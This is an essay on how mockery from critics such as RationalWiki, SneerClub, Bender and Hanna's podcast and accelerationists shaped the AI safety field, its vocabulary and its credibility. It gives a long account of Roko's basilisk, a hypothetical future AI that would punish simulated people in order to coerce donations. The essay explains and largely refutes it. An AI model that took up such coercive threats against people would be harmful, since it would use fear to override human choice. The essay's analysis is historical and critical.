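# How ridicule from outside critics has shaped AI safety: its words, examples, credibility and norms

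## Who has mocked AI safety, and why did they choose mockery?

AI safety is research and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Part of the field deals with accidents and misuse of existing systems. Its best-known and most disputed part deals with the worry that people may build machines more capable than themselves and lose control of them, leading to human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Those who hold this worry call such a danger an existential risk.

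Since about 2010, outsiders have mocked worries about AI's dangers and the people who hold them. The mockers include wiki editors, anonymous forum users, university professors and venture capitalists. They disagree with one another about many things, and while some think AI is too weak to be dangerous, others think it is too valuable to slow down.

### How the field grew, and why it looked funny

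Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on reasoning and AI, founded the field's oldest organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. He then came to fear that a machine more intelligent than people could endanger them, and by 2005 the institute was working on that danger instead. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

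Its audience came from blogging. In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson launched *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about errors of judgement, and early in 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts from it to seed a community site, LessWrong. According to the EA Forum, the site's declared purpose was "refining the art of human rationality", and its regulars became known as rationalists. The readership was small compared with what followed, peaking at just over 15,000 pageviews a day according to LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*. Yudkowsky also wrote a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, published in chapters from 2010 to 2015. Several of MIRI's larger donors first came across the institute through it, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*.

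More money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to the movement, recommended about $2.1 million for MIRI in 2019, and MIRI announced another $7.7 million from the funder in 2020. Some people in this community later founded the AI company Anthropic. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by hundreds of professors and the heads of major AI companies. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute the same year.

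In *Rat Traps*, a fond and exasperated essay on rationalist blogs, the writer Sheon Han lists the habits that made rationalists easy to mock. They said "updating" for changing their minds, worried about "inferential distance" (how much background a listener lacks) and headed their posts with an "epistemic status" (how sure the writer is). They wrote for readers who already knew this jargon, and it was the first thing outsiders noticed. One of the founding essays has an anime-style title, "Tsuyoku Naritai!", or "I want to become stronger". In Han's view, such touches, together with Yudkowsky's opinions about AI, made him "liable to caricature". Han also thinks that rationalists were not especially strange at first and grew stranger because their community rewarded strangeness, whether real or put on.

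The size of the claims also invited mockery. In 2011 MIRI worked out of four apartments in downtown Berkeley, and its subject was the survival of the human species. By 2023 or 2024 it had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The contrast between the apartments and the subject was funny whether or not the argument was sound, which is one reason the laughter is poor evidence about the argument.

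### The mockers, in order of appearance

RationalWiki came first, and it grew out of a dispute over a medical claim. In April 2007 a doctor, Peter Lipson, tried to correct an article linking breast cancer to abortion on Conservapedia, a conservative online encyclopedia. The site's administrators undid his changes and blocked him. Lipson and several others left and in May founded their own wiki to refute pseudoscience and document crank ideas, often satirically. Its editors started an article on LessWrong on 4 May 2010. The wiki has never been large, with about 8,000 articles and 314 active users in March 2026. But in 2015 Andrea Ballatore of Birkbeck, University of London, found that it was the third most visible site in Bing searches for conspiracy theories. In April 2025 its parent foundation settled a defamation suit by agreeing to delete its articles on the plaintiffs.

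LessWrong users read RationalWiki's article on their site. LordSnow (2012) posted a link to it in *RationalWiki's take on LW*, and the thread drew 39 comments. David Gerard, a RationalWiki editor, joined the thread to respond. In *The problem with Rational Wiki*, an anonymous member said the wiki was worth discussing because people were citing it as evidence of LessWrong's reputation elsewhere. The same member noted that LessWrong's own users also disagreed about AI, cryonics and the other topics.

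SneerClub is a forum for mocking rationalists and related groups. LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club* says it began on Reddit in 2016 and that its founders apparently came from another Reddit forum, r/badphilosophy, where people post bad philosophy to laugh at it. One SneerClub regular told a newcomer that the forum split off because too many of the posts on r/badphilosophy were about this one group. SneerClub later opened a second forum on awful.systems, a small independent server. One count of activity there gave 182 monthly users, 332 posts and about 7,900 comments, and in the spring of 2026 most posts drew fewer than forty votes. Gerard posts there as well. The audience is tiny, so if SneerClub has had influence, it has probably been because of who its readers are.

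Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, represents a different kind of critic, the public intellectual who spends a few pages on AI in a book about something else. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker likened the fear of hostile machines to a fear that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will start swooping down on cattle. The book was a bestseller, so the joke probably reached more people than everything on SneerClub.

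The academics who mock AI hype, meaning exaggerated claims about what AI can do, found their format in the summer of 2022. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, had a group chat with colleagues in which, as Bender told Justin Hendrix in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype* (2023), they would "collectively and quietly roll our eyes" at bad claims about AI. Bender usually criticized such claims in a thread of tweets, but an essay by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, which Medium rated as an hour's read, was too long for that. A colleague had already suggested handling long material in the style of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television comedy in which a man and his robots talk over terrible films. Bender, who had never seen the show, asked who wanted to try it, and Hanna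 agreed.

The livestream became a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, in the spring of 2023, and its hosts had made 63 episodes by September 2025. On the anniversary edition of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2025), Hanna said the show had been downloaded 250,000 times, with about half of the downloads coming that year, after the two had published a book, *The AI Con*. That is a respectable audience for two academics but a small one for broadcasting, and Bender told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, that the podcast did not yet have "a huge listenership". The show mostly targets product claims, bad research and credulous journalism, and treats AI safety as one source of hype among several. Bender opened an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2024) by promising "some doomers to deflate", a doomer being someone who thinks that AI may well bring catastrophe.

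The last group, which wants AI to advance faster, also likes to use this word. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, formed online in 2022 around the belief that unrestricted technological progress will solve poverty, war and climate change. Its followers call their opponents doomers and "decels", for decelerationists. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape and of one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, wrote the movement's manifesto in 2023. The group's reach comes more from money than from readers, and that money gave it political access that the wiki editors lacked.

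### Why they mock

SneerClub's moderators write in the forum's sidebar, "This is sneer club, not debate club. Unless it's amusing debate." They describe the forum's business as "Hurling ordure at the TREACLES", a pun on TESCREAL, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's acronym for seven ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they consider one bundle. The moderators also warn users above all not to debate any "race scientists" who sneak in, and say they will delete them. So the moderators reject debate partly to deny certain people a hearing and partly because they prefer jokes.

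An old thread from SneerClub's time on Reddit shows the preference. A visitor who had searched for "effective altruism" while looking for a good way to give to charity landed on the forum and asked what it was. The visitor got a clear answer and suggested putting it at the top of the page. "But that is no fun," a regular replied. Another user, who thought a clearer description might bring in recruits, was laughed at for wanting to "grow the movement". Someone else offered the slogan "Eight lives saved per post made", a parody of how effective altruists account for donations. People who talk like this get company from the forum and are not trying to convert LessWrong. One new arrival had been "increasingly worried I was the only one" who distrusted the rationalists. A computer scientist explained their disgust as a professional's reaction to people who butcher the subject.

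Bender and Hanna want mockery to achieve much more, and call their approach "ridicule as praxis". Praxis is an old term on the left for action that puts theory into practice. They have given several reasons for this approach over the years, and some could be right even if others are wrong.

One reason for mockery is to deflate hype. *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back*, an interview recorded by the radio programme This Is Hell! when *The AI Con* came out, argues that hype makes a text generator look like more than it is, and that a solemn rebuttal partly preserves this impression by treating the claim as worth serious attention. On this view, laughter exposes the claim as empty and makes room for questions the hype had crowded out, about energy use, underpaid labour and who holds power. The argument has some force as an account of how prestige works, but it depends on the claim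 actually being empty. The interview also says of the technology's output, "It is mid", slang for mediocre, and that is a factual claim which can become false as systems improve. Where a system can do what its makers advertise, ridiculing the advertisement misleads the audience the ridicule was meant to protect.

Another reason is that mockery takes little time. Plenty of people earn a living by promoting AI, but a journalist once pointed out to Bender that nobody gets paid to combat the hype. Bender and Hanna have other jobs and cannot answer every hour-long essay point by point, but they can read it aloud to each other and groan. Critics on Twitter complained that the pair never began by granting how impressive the technology was. Hanna told Hendrix that it already has legions of celebrators, and said, "We don't have to celebrate it to criticize them."

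In the show's opening line, the hosts "seek catharsis in this age of AI hype", and Bender has called the podcast "therapeutic and irreverent". At a book event in Seattle, Anna Lauren Hoffmann pointed out that the characters in the television series are prisoners who are forced to watch the films, and asked why anyone would do it by choice. Bender answered that nobody has much choice, since everyone has to live through the hype, and that the podcast is a way to bear it.

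The jokes also hold an audience together. Hanna described the people who came to the early livestreams as "dedicated fellow travelers". At the end of 2025, in *Fresh AI Hell, Wrapped*, Hanna, Muldowney and Bender (2025) thanked listeners for joining them on "this journey of ridicule as praxis" and singled out the people who made jokes in the live chat. The jokes can build this solidarity without affecting their targets. Bender thought that most of the people the hosts had targeted by mid-2023 either did not know about it or had decided not to draw attention to it.

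Some critics make the bolder claim that ridicule also works outside the chat room. 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)* promised to explain "why ridicule works to keep big tech's claims in check". Hanna has suggested that trolling puts children off chatbots, because "kids know what's not cool". Ridicule may plausibly have these wider effects, but this is the part of the case with the least evidence. Asked in 2025 how the project was going, Hanna told Hendrix that educating the public had been fruitful and educating policymakers "really awful". The evidence of success with the public was grateful comments, but people who write in to thank a podcast had mostly made up their minds before listening.

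Accelerationists mock AI safety because they believe faster technology is what ends poverty and war. On that view, anyone who asks for a delay is either a coward or a fool, and a one-word label is enough to answer them.

Yudkowsky offered his own explanation for this kind of mockery in a comment that LessWrong Wiki reproduces in full. He described a "Sneer Club" as a standard thing on the internet, a group of people who gather to pick on designated targets, enjoy landing what feel like good hits, and congratulate one another on them. He supposed that such clubs attract bullies and turn on anyone who seems to threaten their standing, especially nerds who talk about science as if it made them better than other people. His example was RationalWiki, which he guessed had begun as a club for sneering at homeopathy and branched out to everything else because its members were pleased with their own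 wit. The founders of the SneerClub forum took its name from this insult and pinned the comment in the sidebar.

Yudkowsky's guess about RationalWiki's origin was wrong, since its founders came from Conservapedia, though it did branch out. His comment is a fairly accurate description of what goes on in such places, and it overlaps with what SneerClub's regulars say about themselves, which is that they come for the fun and the company. The dispute is over whether the target deserves the mockery. Yudkowsky's theory can't settle that, because cruel people can be right. He concedes this when he writes that a club for sneering at religious people would attract the same bullies, even though he believes God does not exist.

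### Ridicule and sober criticism

Ridicule-based criticism relies mainly on mockery, satire or contempt, though it may also include an argument. Sober criticism uses argument and evidence without demeaning its target. The same person often does both, so it is better to classify remarks than people.

Rationalists like to ask each other for the probability that AI will kill everyone. A SneerClub poster on the awful.systems forum mocked the habit with a pun on "joint probability", the statistical term for the chance that two things both happen. He described the method as "smoke a joint and give a probability".

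A user of the older Reddit forum criticized the same numbers without much joking. The user argued that nobody knows how intelligence works, and that it may be a bundle of trade-offs rather than a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing, an idea they credited to the essayist Maciej Cegłowski. A very intelligent machine might still lose to humans because there are so many of them, or might never get the materials it needed. The user therefore called the estimates of doom "made up", since people chose values that felt right and couldn't derive them from experience. The user thought this mattered because people who decide by multiplying probabilities and stakes will move money and careers based on such estimates, perhaps away from ecology or nuclear disarmament. The user admitted to having no better evidence than the rationalists did.

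Both remarks object that there is no method behind the number. Another user answered the long comment by arguing that if nobody knows whether intelligence is a bundle of trade-offs, or what an AI's motives would be, that is a reason to pay somebody to find out. The reply is fair, and it was possible because the critic had laid out premises. The remark about the joint offers no premises to answer, so readers can only laugh or take offence. Either reaction spreads the objection without making it stronger or weaker.

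Plenty of criticism mixes mockery with argument. Han claims to reach for an EpiPen at each new declaration of "epistemic status", but the essay would still make an argument without its jokes. "Hurling ordure at the TREACLES", by contrast, consists entirely of jokes.

### How to tell whether ridicule changed anything

Mockery is an easy explanation when people in AI safety stop using a word or a favourite example. Three checks help to test whether it is right.

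The best evidence that ridicule changed someone's course is that person saying so, but even this needs care. One such person in the Reddit thread was an engineering graduate who was applying for master's degrees and considering a career in AI safety. The graduate asked why the forum thought existential risk was a matter for charlatans, read the long reply about made-up numbers, admitted to "a bit of a panic", and ended up leaning towards more immediate problems such as global health. The mocking forum had apparently helped to steer a potential recruit away, but the sober comment had the most influence. Testimony can also understate or overstate the effect of ridicule, because few people like to admit that a joke embarrassed them into anything, while people with a grievance against the mockers have reason to exaggerate the damage.

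The next check is timing. If ridicule caused a change, the change must have come after it, and reasonably soon after. Dates are better for ruling out an explanation than for proving one. For example, Roko's basilisk, the notorious post about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it, can't have prompted RationalWiki to take up LessWrong. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the wiki's article to eleven weeks before the post.

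The last step is to look for a rival cause, something other than mockery that would have produced the same change. An example from Bender and Hanna's podcast shows how hard this can be. In 2023 a group at Microsoft published a paper on "sparks" of general intelligence in the language model GPT-4. It cited a 1994 letter on intelligence research, with 52 signatories, that Hanna considers racist. The two hosts attacked the citation, and the paper's lead author got in touch and removed it. When Hanna told Hendrix the story as an example of the show getting a response, Bender would not claim the credit for the podcast, saying "I was also making noise about it on Twitter." The timing fits, and there was direct contact with the person who made the change, but it is still impossible to say whether the change came from the comedy, the tweets, or the awkwardness of defending that letter once anyone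 had noticed it.

In most cases, the effect of ridicule is harder to isolate than in this one, because more was going on. There is no unmocked AI safety movement to compare with. Ridicule and sober criticism of the same fault tend to appear in the same month, often from the same people. The field also grew between 2010 and 2023 from a few apartments in Berkeley to government institutes on two continents. A movement that starts writing for ministers and journal referees will drop its anime titles even if nobody has laughed at them, and its members will have less use for imaginary AI systems once real ones start to misbehave. Mockery clearly deserves some of the credit for a change only where the mockers noticed a fault that sober critics had missed, or where the person who made the change said the joke was the cause.

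## How did one deleted forum post come to stand for the whole field?

Roko's basilisk is probably the best-known post on LessWrong. It is an argument about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did too little to help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post in July 2010 and banned the subject for years, and critics have retold the argument ever since as an example of what people in AI safety believe.

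### What Roko argued

Roko Mijic was a prolific LessWrong user and, in the summer of 2010, an intern at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. On 22 July he wrote that some of the institute's donors wanted to give everything they could to the cause, and that their partners were threatening to leave them over the money. The next day he posted a solution. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* preserves the central paragraph of that post.

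The argument starts from an AI that Yudkowsky had proposed and the institute hoped somebody would build. It would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and then act on it. About 150,000 people die every day, so the sooner this machine arrived, the more lives it would save, and it would have reason to want to arrive sooner. It could not change the past, but people living before it could try to predict its behaviour. If they expected it to punish anyone who had known about the danger from AI and held money back, some of them would give more. So the machine might have a reason to be the kind that punishes.

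Once the machine exists, it gains nothing by punishing anyone. Roko answered this objection with an idea from decision theory, which LessWrong users usually explained through Newcomb's paradox. A near-perfect predictor offers you an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box, and you may take both or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to leave the $1,000 behind, and nothing if it did not. Because the money is already in place, taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking one, yet people who take only the closed box almost always get $1 million. Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory" recommends taking only the closed box. It holds that you should choose as though you were also settling every accurate prediction of your choice, and that you should stick to a good policy even after it can no longer benefit you. Roko reasoned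 that a machine built to follow such a theory could stick to a threat.

The machine's victims might have died centuries earlier, so it would punish simulations of them. That frightens only people who believe, as Yudkowsky did, that a perfect copy of their mind would be them. The threat also works only on people who have heard of it, so by the post's own logic, anyone who read it was now exposed. A commenter compared this to "BLIT", David Langford's story about images called basilisks that kill whoever looks at them, and early in 2011 another user coined the name.

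Roko called the punishment unjust, though "oh-so-very utilitarian", and instead of concluding that everybody should obey, he wanted the institute to change its design to one that couldn't threaten its own supporters. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring the institute a mob with pitchforks rather than donations, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side. In the meantime he suggested buying a lottery ticket and sincerely promising the winnings to AI research, and when someone asked whether he was really doing this, he said "Sure." Many LessWrong users believed that every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so the ticket would win in some branch and the buyer would donate the money there, which might satisfy the machine.

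Most of the other commenters rejected the argument. One reason, given in LessWrong's wiki entry *Roko's basilisk*, is that an agent can keep such promises without being open to blackmail. Nobody has a reason to threaten someone who never gives in. Blackmail across time would also require each side to know the other in great detail, and no human can model a superintelligence that well. Yudkowsky added that one could just as easily imagine an AI with the opposite demands. People have long made the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the possible punishment for not believing is infinite. They point out that another god might punish believers. In 2020 Roko said that this objection also defeats the basilisk.

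### The deletion

Yudkowsky disagreed with the argument and was furious that Roko had published it. His reply began, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot," and went on in capitals to forbid thinking about blackmail by superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive. He called Roko's idea "a genuinely dangerous thought". According to RationalWiki, he deleted the post and its discussion within four hours. His notice said that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He thought this was reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case".

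Moderators then removed later mentions across the site, leaving pages filled with the words "comment deleted". One user threatened that for every post they removed, he would email right-wing bloggers to make some harmful regulation slightly more likely, and so slightly increase the risk of the world ending. Yudkowsky did not give in. Roko deleted everything he had written and left. He came back briefly some months later to say he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas".

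The ban made the argument look stronger than it was. LessWrong taught its users to treat the beliefs of well-informed people as evidence. In one thread about the ban, a user found it hard to believe that people who wrote such good essays "could be so wrong", and wondered whether they had seen something he had missed. Another argued that an ideal reasoner would consider the censor's record and think the idea more likely to be dangerous. A third replied that you should first lower your opinion of the censor. They would not have had this conversation if Yudkowsky had left the post up for users to downvote, as happened with most silly extrapolations on the site.

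The deletion also hurt the people Yudkowsky had meant to protect. The deleted threads were full of refutations, which frightened readers could no longer see. According to RationalWiki's editors, their article on LessWrong was about the only page on the internet that mentioned the subject, and distressed LessWrong readers began emailing them for help. So they wrote a separate article with a section for those readers. It lists everything that would have to be true for the threat to work, explains why ignoring blackmail defeats it, and suggests seeing a therapist if the anxiety persists. We have only the editors' word for the emails, and the story reflects well on them. But RationalWiki, which existed largely to make fun of cranks, did give worried readers the arguments that LessWrong had removed.

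### From RationalWiki to Elon Musk

The *Observer*, a New York newspaper, ran a rumour about the deleted thread in 2012, and noticeable numbers of people began searching for "Roko's basilisk" late that year. In June 2014 a user of the link-sharing site MetaFilter posted *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), which opened with RationalWiki's description of LessWrong users suffering "serious psychological distress". A month later David Auerbach's *Slate* article, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", asked why techno-futurists were so freaked out by the basilisk. It became the most-read article on *Slate*. Auerbach wrote that believing in the basilisk might be "a referendum on autism", but he never established how many LessWrong users believed in it.

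Wikipedia's article on LessWrong had a section about the basilisk within days. Later that year xkcd, a web comic popular among programmers, included it in a strip about an AI in a box. The caption shown when a reader hovers over the picture is about building an AI to torment everyone who failed to make fun of the people worried about the basilisk.

Celebrities then carried the story to people who had never heard of LessWrong. The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video. Elon Musk thought of the same pun in 2018 and contacted her, and they became a couple. Journalists had to explain the joke. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, for example, also explains Newcomb's paradox.

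Scholars also relied on a copy of the post kept by critics. In *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler studied the basilisk as a form of unacknowledged religion. Her reference list marks Roko's post as deleted by LessWrong and points to a copy on RationalWiki. Because Yudkowsky had deleted the original, anyone who wanted to check it would read it on a site that ridiculed him, surrounded by that site's commentary.

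### How nightmares became breakdowns

The story grew as people retold it, which is easiest to see in what they wrote about how the post affected its readers.

| Writer | Date | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Roko | July 2010 | One person at the institute had "terrible nightmares" |
| Yudkowsky | July 2010 | "Psychological damage to at least some readers" |
| The *Observer* | 2012 | A rumour that one reader had a nervous breakdown |
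| RationalWiki | By June 2014 | "Serious psychological distress" among some people |
| Auerbach in *Slate* | July 2014 | Nightmares for several users, "to the point of breakdown" |
| Wikipedia | By 2021 | "Nervous breakdowns" among some readers, on Yudkowsky's authority |

The person with the nightmares eventually gave an account in private messages, which another LessWrong user published. This person had been a visiting fellow at the institute in 2009 and 2010, and had felt anxious, then and earlier, about simulations and blackmail by future machines in general. An observer would hardly have noticed the anxiety, which never amounted to a breakdown and had faded long ago. Roko's post can't have caused it, because he was describing a worry that somebody already had.

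Hostile writers did only some of the exaggerating. Yudkowsky took the largest single step on the first day, when he went from one colleague's bad dreams to psychological damage among readers. He may have had other readers in mind, but he gave no details, and once he banned the subject nobody could ask. Auerbach then attributed the breakdowns to Yudkowsky, and a Wikipedia editor dropped the words "to the point of". When LessWrong users finally checked the footnotes, they found that one source did not mention breakdowns, another reported a rumour, and the third was *Slate*. Wikipedia's current article on the basilisk treats the reports of panic as exaggerated.

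### The charge against David Gerard

David Gerard, the RationalWiki editor, has been a volunteer administrator on Wikipedia since 2004 and has edited it more than 200,000 times. In 2024 a blogger who writes as TracingWoodgrains published a long investigation of him. The blogger accuses Gerard of writing the hostile version of LessWrong's history on RationalWiki and then using his knowledge of Wikipedia's rules to get it included there.

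Gerard was a LessWrong regular before he became its enemy. From October 2010 he posted over three thousand comments there, most of them friendly, and RationalWiki's early article on the site was affectionate in places. But the ban appalled him. He called it "a defining moment in the history of LessWrong" and predicted that it would be in every history of the site forever. The prediction came true, partly because of his own efforts. From early 2013 he edited RationalWiki's basilisk article hundreds of times. Two days after the *Slate* piece he began editing Wikipedia's article on LessWrong, and he became its most frequent editor. When others folded the basilisk into the site's general history, he restored its separate section. He also argued for a sentence implying that the taboo had lasted five years, and six months after losing that argument he put the sentence back.

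The worst example in the investigation concerns a separate issue, the supposed link between LessWrong and neoreaction, an online movement that wants to replace democracy with rule from above. Gerard spent months helping his friend Elizabeth Sandifer research, edit and publicise a book, *Neoreaction: A Basilisk*, which cites RationalWiki's basilisk article. An acquaintance of theirs reviewed the book, and Gerard then cited the review on Wikipedia as evidence of the link. Wikipedia forbids editors to publish their own research, but Gerard did so indirectly by citing a review of a book he had helped research.

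TracingWoodgrains says he is not neutral. He has friends among the rationalists, has followed Gerard for years and has strong opinions about him. One reader who admired the investigation still thought it understated how much neoreactionaries and rationalists mix. Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, so anyone can check the dates and the wording. But TracingWoodgrains is interpreting Gerard's state of mind when he describes him as a man who loved the early internet and turned bitter.

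Gerard declined to comment for the investigation, since he could not see it as "any sort of productive use of my time". On Wikipedia he had defended himself at length, writing that a promotional tone had no place in an encyclopedia and that articles should follow what reliable sources report. He also argued that a critic of a fringe movement does not have the same conflict of interest as a member. That argument has some merit in general, but it is weak when the critic has helped to produce the source. In a similar case, Gerard had given a *New York Times* reporter material about the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander while editing Wikipedia's article on him. Wikipedia's editors considered that case in 2021 and banned Gerard from the topic.

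This doesn't show that he made the basilisk famous. The *Observer* had the rumour before he began working on RationalWiki's separate article. *Slate* published before he touched the subject on Wikipedia, and a different administrator added the section there. No one has shown that he influenced Grimes or Musk. His work on RationalWiki probably did help, because curious people could find the story there, and MetaFilter users were reading RationalWiki's wording a month before *Slate*'s article. On Wikipedia, he seems mainly to have kept the story prominent when other editors would have let it shrink.

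### What the critics got right and wrong

The critics were right about the ban, and nobody at LessWrong now seems to dispute that. Yudkowsky has called removing the post "a huge mistake". The wiki entry on LessWrong acknowledges that the ban backfired by drawing outsiders to a subject they would otherwise have ignored.

Outside critics were wrong that LessWrong's users generally accepted the argument. But people naturally assume that someone who bans an idea as dangerous believes it, and the ban kept users from correcting that impression. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a more careful outsider's blog post, describes the basilisk as "basically a meme used to mock LW" and says it is unclear how seriously people there took it. The post treats only the ban as certain.

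A 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former users provides a little direct evidence. Of about 1,600 respondents, 1,275 said they had never felt any anxiety about the basilisk, 189 said they had but only because they worried about everything, and 142, nearly nine percent, gave a plain yes. RationalWiki's editors point out that the respondents chose themselves, and they see a "non-negligible" concern in the result. But feeling anxious about a scary story is different from believing it, and these people were answering after two years of articles that described the basilisk as terrifying. Michael Anissimov, who had once handled advocacy for MIRI, complained in 2013 that people were "foolish" not to take the basilisk seriously, which suggests that most of them didn't.

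A few people did take ideas of this kind very seriously. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a breakaway group called the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota had come to expect eternal torture by a coalition of unfriendly AIs for trying to save the world. This only loosely resembles Roko's version, in which a friendly AI tortures those who try too little.

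The critics also got the purpose of the post wrong. RationalWiki used to introduce the basilisk as an argument "used to try and suggest" that people should adopt certain beliefs about the singularity, or even donate money. Business Insider and others then said the moral was to help the robots. None of them produced an example of anyone raising money this way. Roko had drawn nearly the opposite lesson, that nobody should build an AI capable of such a threat. He did talk about giving more, and about promising lottery winnings, so the misreading had some basis. It matters because it makes a bad argument on a forum look like a religious scheme to get money through threats.

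RationalWiki's best point is that Yudkowsky and LessWrong both endorsed "almost all of the premises" of the basilisk, though its editors grant that neither endorsed the basilisk itself. That's largely true, and it is fair to ask what is wrong with ideas that a clever and sincere user could combine into the basilisk. Defenders answer that the main refutation uses the same decision theory, which gives an agent every reason to ignore blackmail. Philosophers with no connection to LessWrong also disagree about Newcomb's paradox, so an interest in it is not a sign of crankery.

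### What the mockery changed

LessWrong's moderators lifted the ban in October 2015 and published the wiki entry. The user who announced this hoped the entry would reduce guesswork by outsiders, and named *Slate* and RationalWiki among the places where outsiders had guessed wrong. Yudkowsky had posted his fullest explanation on Reddit on 7 August 2014, three weeks after the *Slate* article. Bad publicity appears to have prompted both his explanation and the moderators' decision.

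In the early threads, users including Gerard politely objected that a site about clear thinking should be able to discuss a failure of its own, and that outsiders could not trust claims of a danger that nobody would explain. The ban stayed for years anyway. It ended because so many people had heard of the basilisk that the ban no longer protected anyone. Ridicule had helped to spread the story, but so had curiosity, and a respectful article with as many readers might have had the same effect.

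In the Reddit comment, Yudkowsky wrote that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko. He said he was shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured had immediately posted it on the public internet. He said he had never believed that a friendly AI would do such a thing. But in 2010 nobody had checked whether a repaired version of the argument might work, and he thought common sense forbade spreading a possible "information hazard", meaning true information that could cause harm if spread. He wrote this four years later, with his reputation at stake. The word "hopefully" in his original notice fits this account because it suggests he doubted the argument but wasn't sure, though the phrase "a genuinely dangerous thought" fits less well.

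His defence conflates two different harms. If some version of the argument were sound, reading about it might expose people to a threat, which would be an information hazard in the strict sense. If every version is unsound, the only harm is distress, and the best treatment for that is a good refutation. Deleting the thread made sense as a response to the first harm, but it aggravated the second, which was the only one anybody had evidence of.

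LessWrong's wiki editors concluded only that someone who holds a serious information hazard should be careful about suppressing it in public. They still believed that some information is better left unpublished, and users who find the basilisk silly still defend that view, usually adding that the basilisk is a poor example of it. One of these users questioned whether censorship backfires as often as people think, since nobody hears about the cases where it works. He pointed out that moderators of a large technology forum on Reddit had a program that silently removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. On this view, Yudkowsky's mistake was reacting so loudly. That may be so, but quiet deletions, if discovered, also harm a forum whose users are supposed to reason in the open.

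It is difficult to say whether the affair made secrecy harder to defend. It gave critics a ready answer to anyone in the field who asks to be trusted about an unexplained danger, which matters now that companies sometimes withhold AI models as too dangerous to release. But it did not stop the field from keeping secrets. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default.

### The basilisk in 2026

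Sixteen years later, people still use the story to argue that nobody should listen to warnings about AI. In July 2026, West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) reprinted a passage by Carl Brown, who makes the *Internet of Bugs* videos about software. Brown points out that the basilisk first appeared on Yudkowsky's site and that Yudkowsky co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He offers the argument as a sample of the "crazy" underneath all talk of superintelligence, and quotes *Slate*'s sentence about users on the point of breakdown. He concedes that some "doomers" deny believing any version of the argument, but says the story still shows what powers rationalists imagine an AI could have. The blogger makes no such concession and writes about what "terrorized all these True Believers", which turns one colleague's bad dreams into the terror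 of a whole movement.

Albert Burneko made more interesting use of the basilisk that September in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026). Two Anthropic researchers had written on Twitter that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and one of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned. Burneko opens with the basilisk, which he describes as popular among rationalists and effective altruists, and says its moral is that it is wise to help build the machine. He then accuses the researchers of the same trick. He argues that by talking about extinction while going to work every morning, they make AI seem inevitable and change the question from whether to build it to how. He thinks the industry wants people to forget that they can decide together not to permit a technology that might kill them all.

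That is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on the basilisk. Burneko uses the basilisk to show what sort of people he is talking about, and for that he needs the version in which Roko tells everyone to help build the AI. But Roko wanted nobody to build it, and Yudkowsky, on whose site he posted, now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

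## Which of the field's words came from its mockers?

Critics have supplied several of the words now used in arguments about AI safety. Some began as insults, others came from serious papers and essays, and a few had nothing to do with AI safety at first.

### "Doomer" and "decel"

"Doomer" is older than the dispute about AI. In the 2000s, people on peak-oil forums used it for those who expected civilization to collapse when oil ran short. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan gave the name to a cartoon of a hopeless young man with a cigarette. In 2022 and 2023, the word became common for people worried about AI, still carrying these associations. Calling someone a doomer suggests that their pessimism is a mood and that their arguments need no answer.

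Two groups that dislike each other took up the word "doomer" at about the same time. Accelerationists used it for anyone who wanted to slow AI down. So did Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement and now considers it dangerous. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres wrote of a "'doomer' freak-out" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The mockers formed the word by adding a suffix to "doom", which rationalists already used in "p(doom)", their name for their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

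Only accelerationists use "decel". It rhymes with "incel", an internet term for men who are bitter about not having sex. The insult works only on people who already think slowing technology is shameful, which is probably why it has spread less widely than "doomer".

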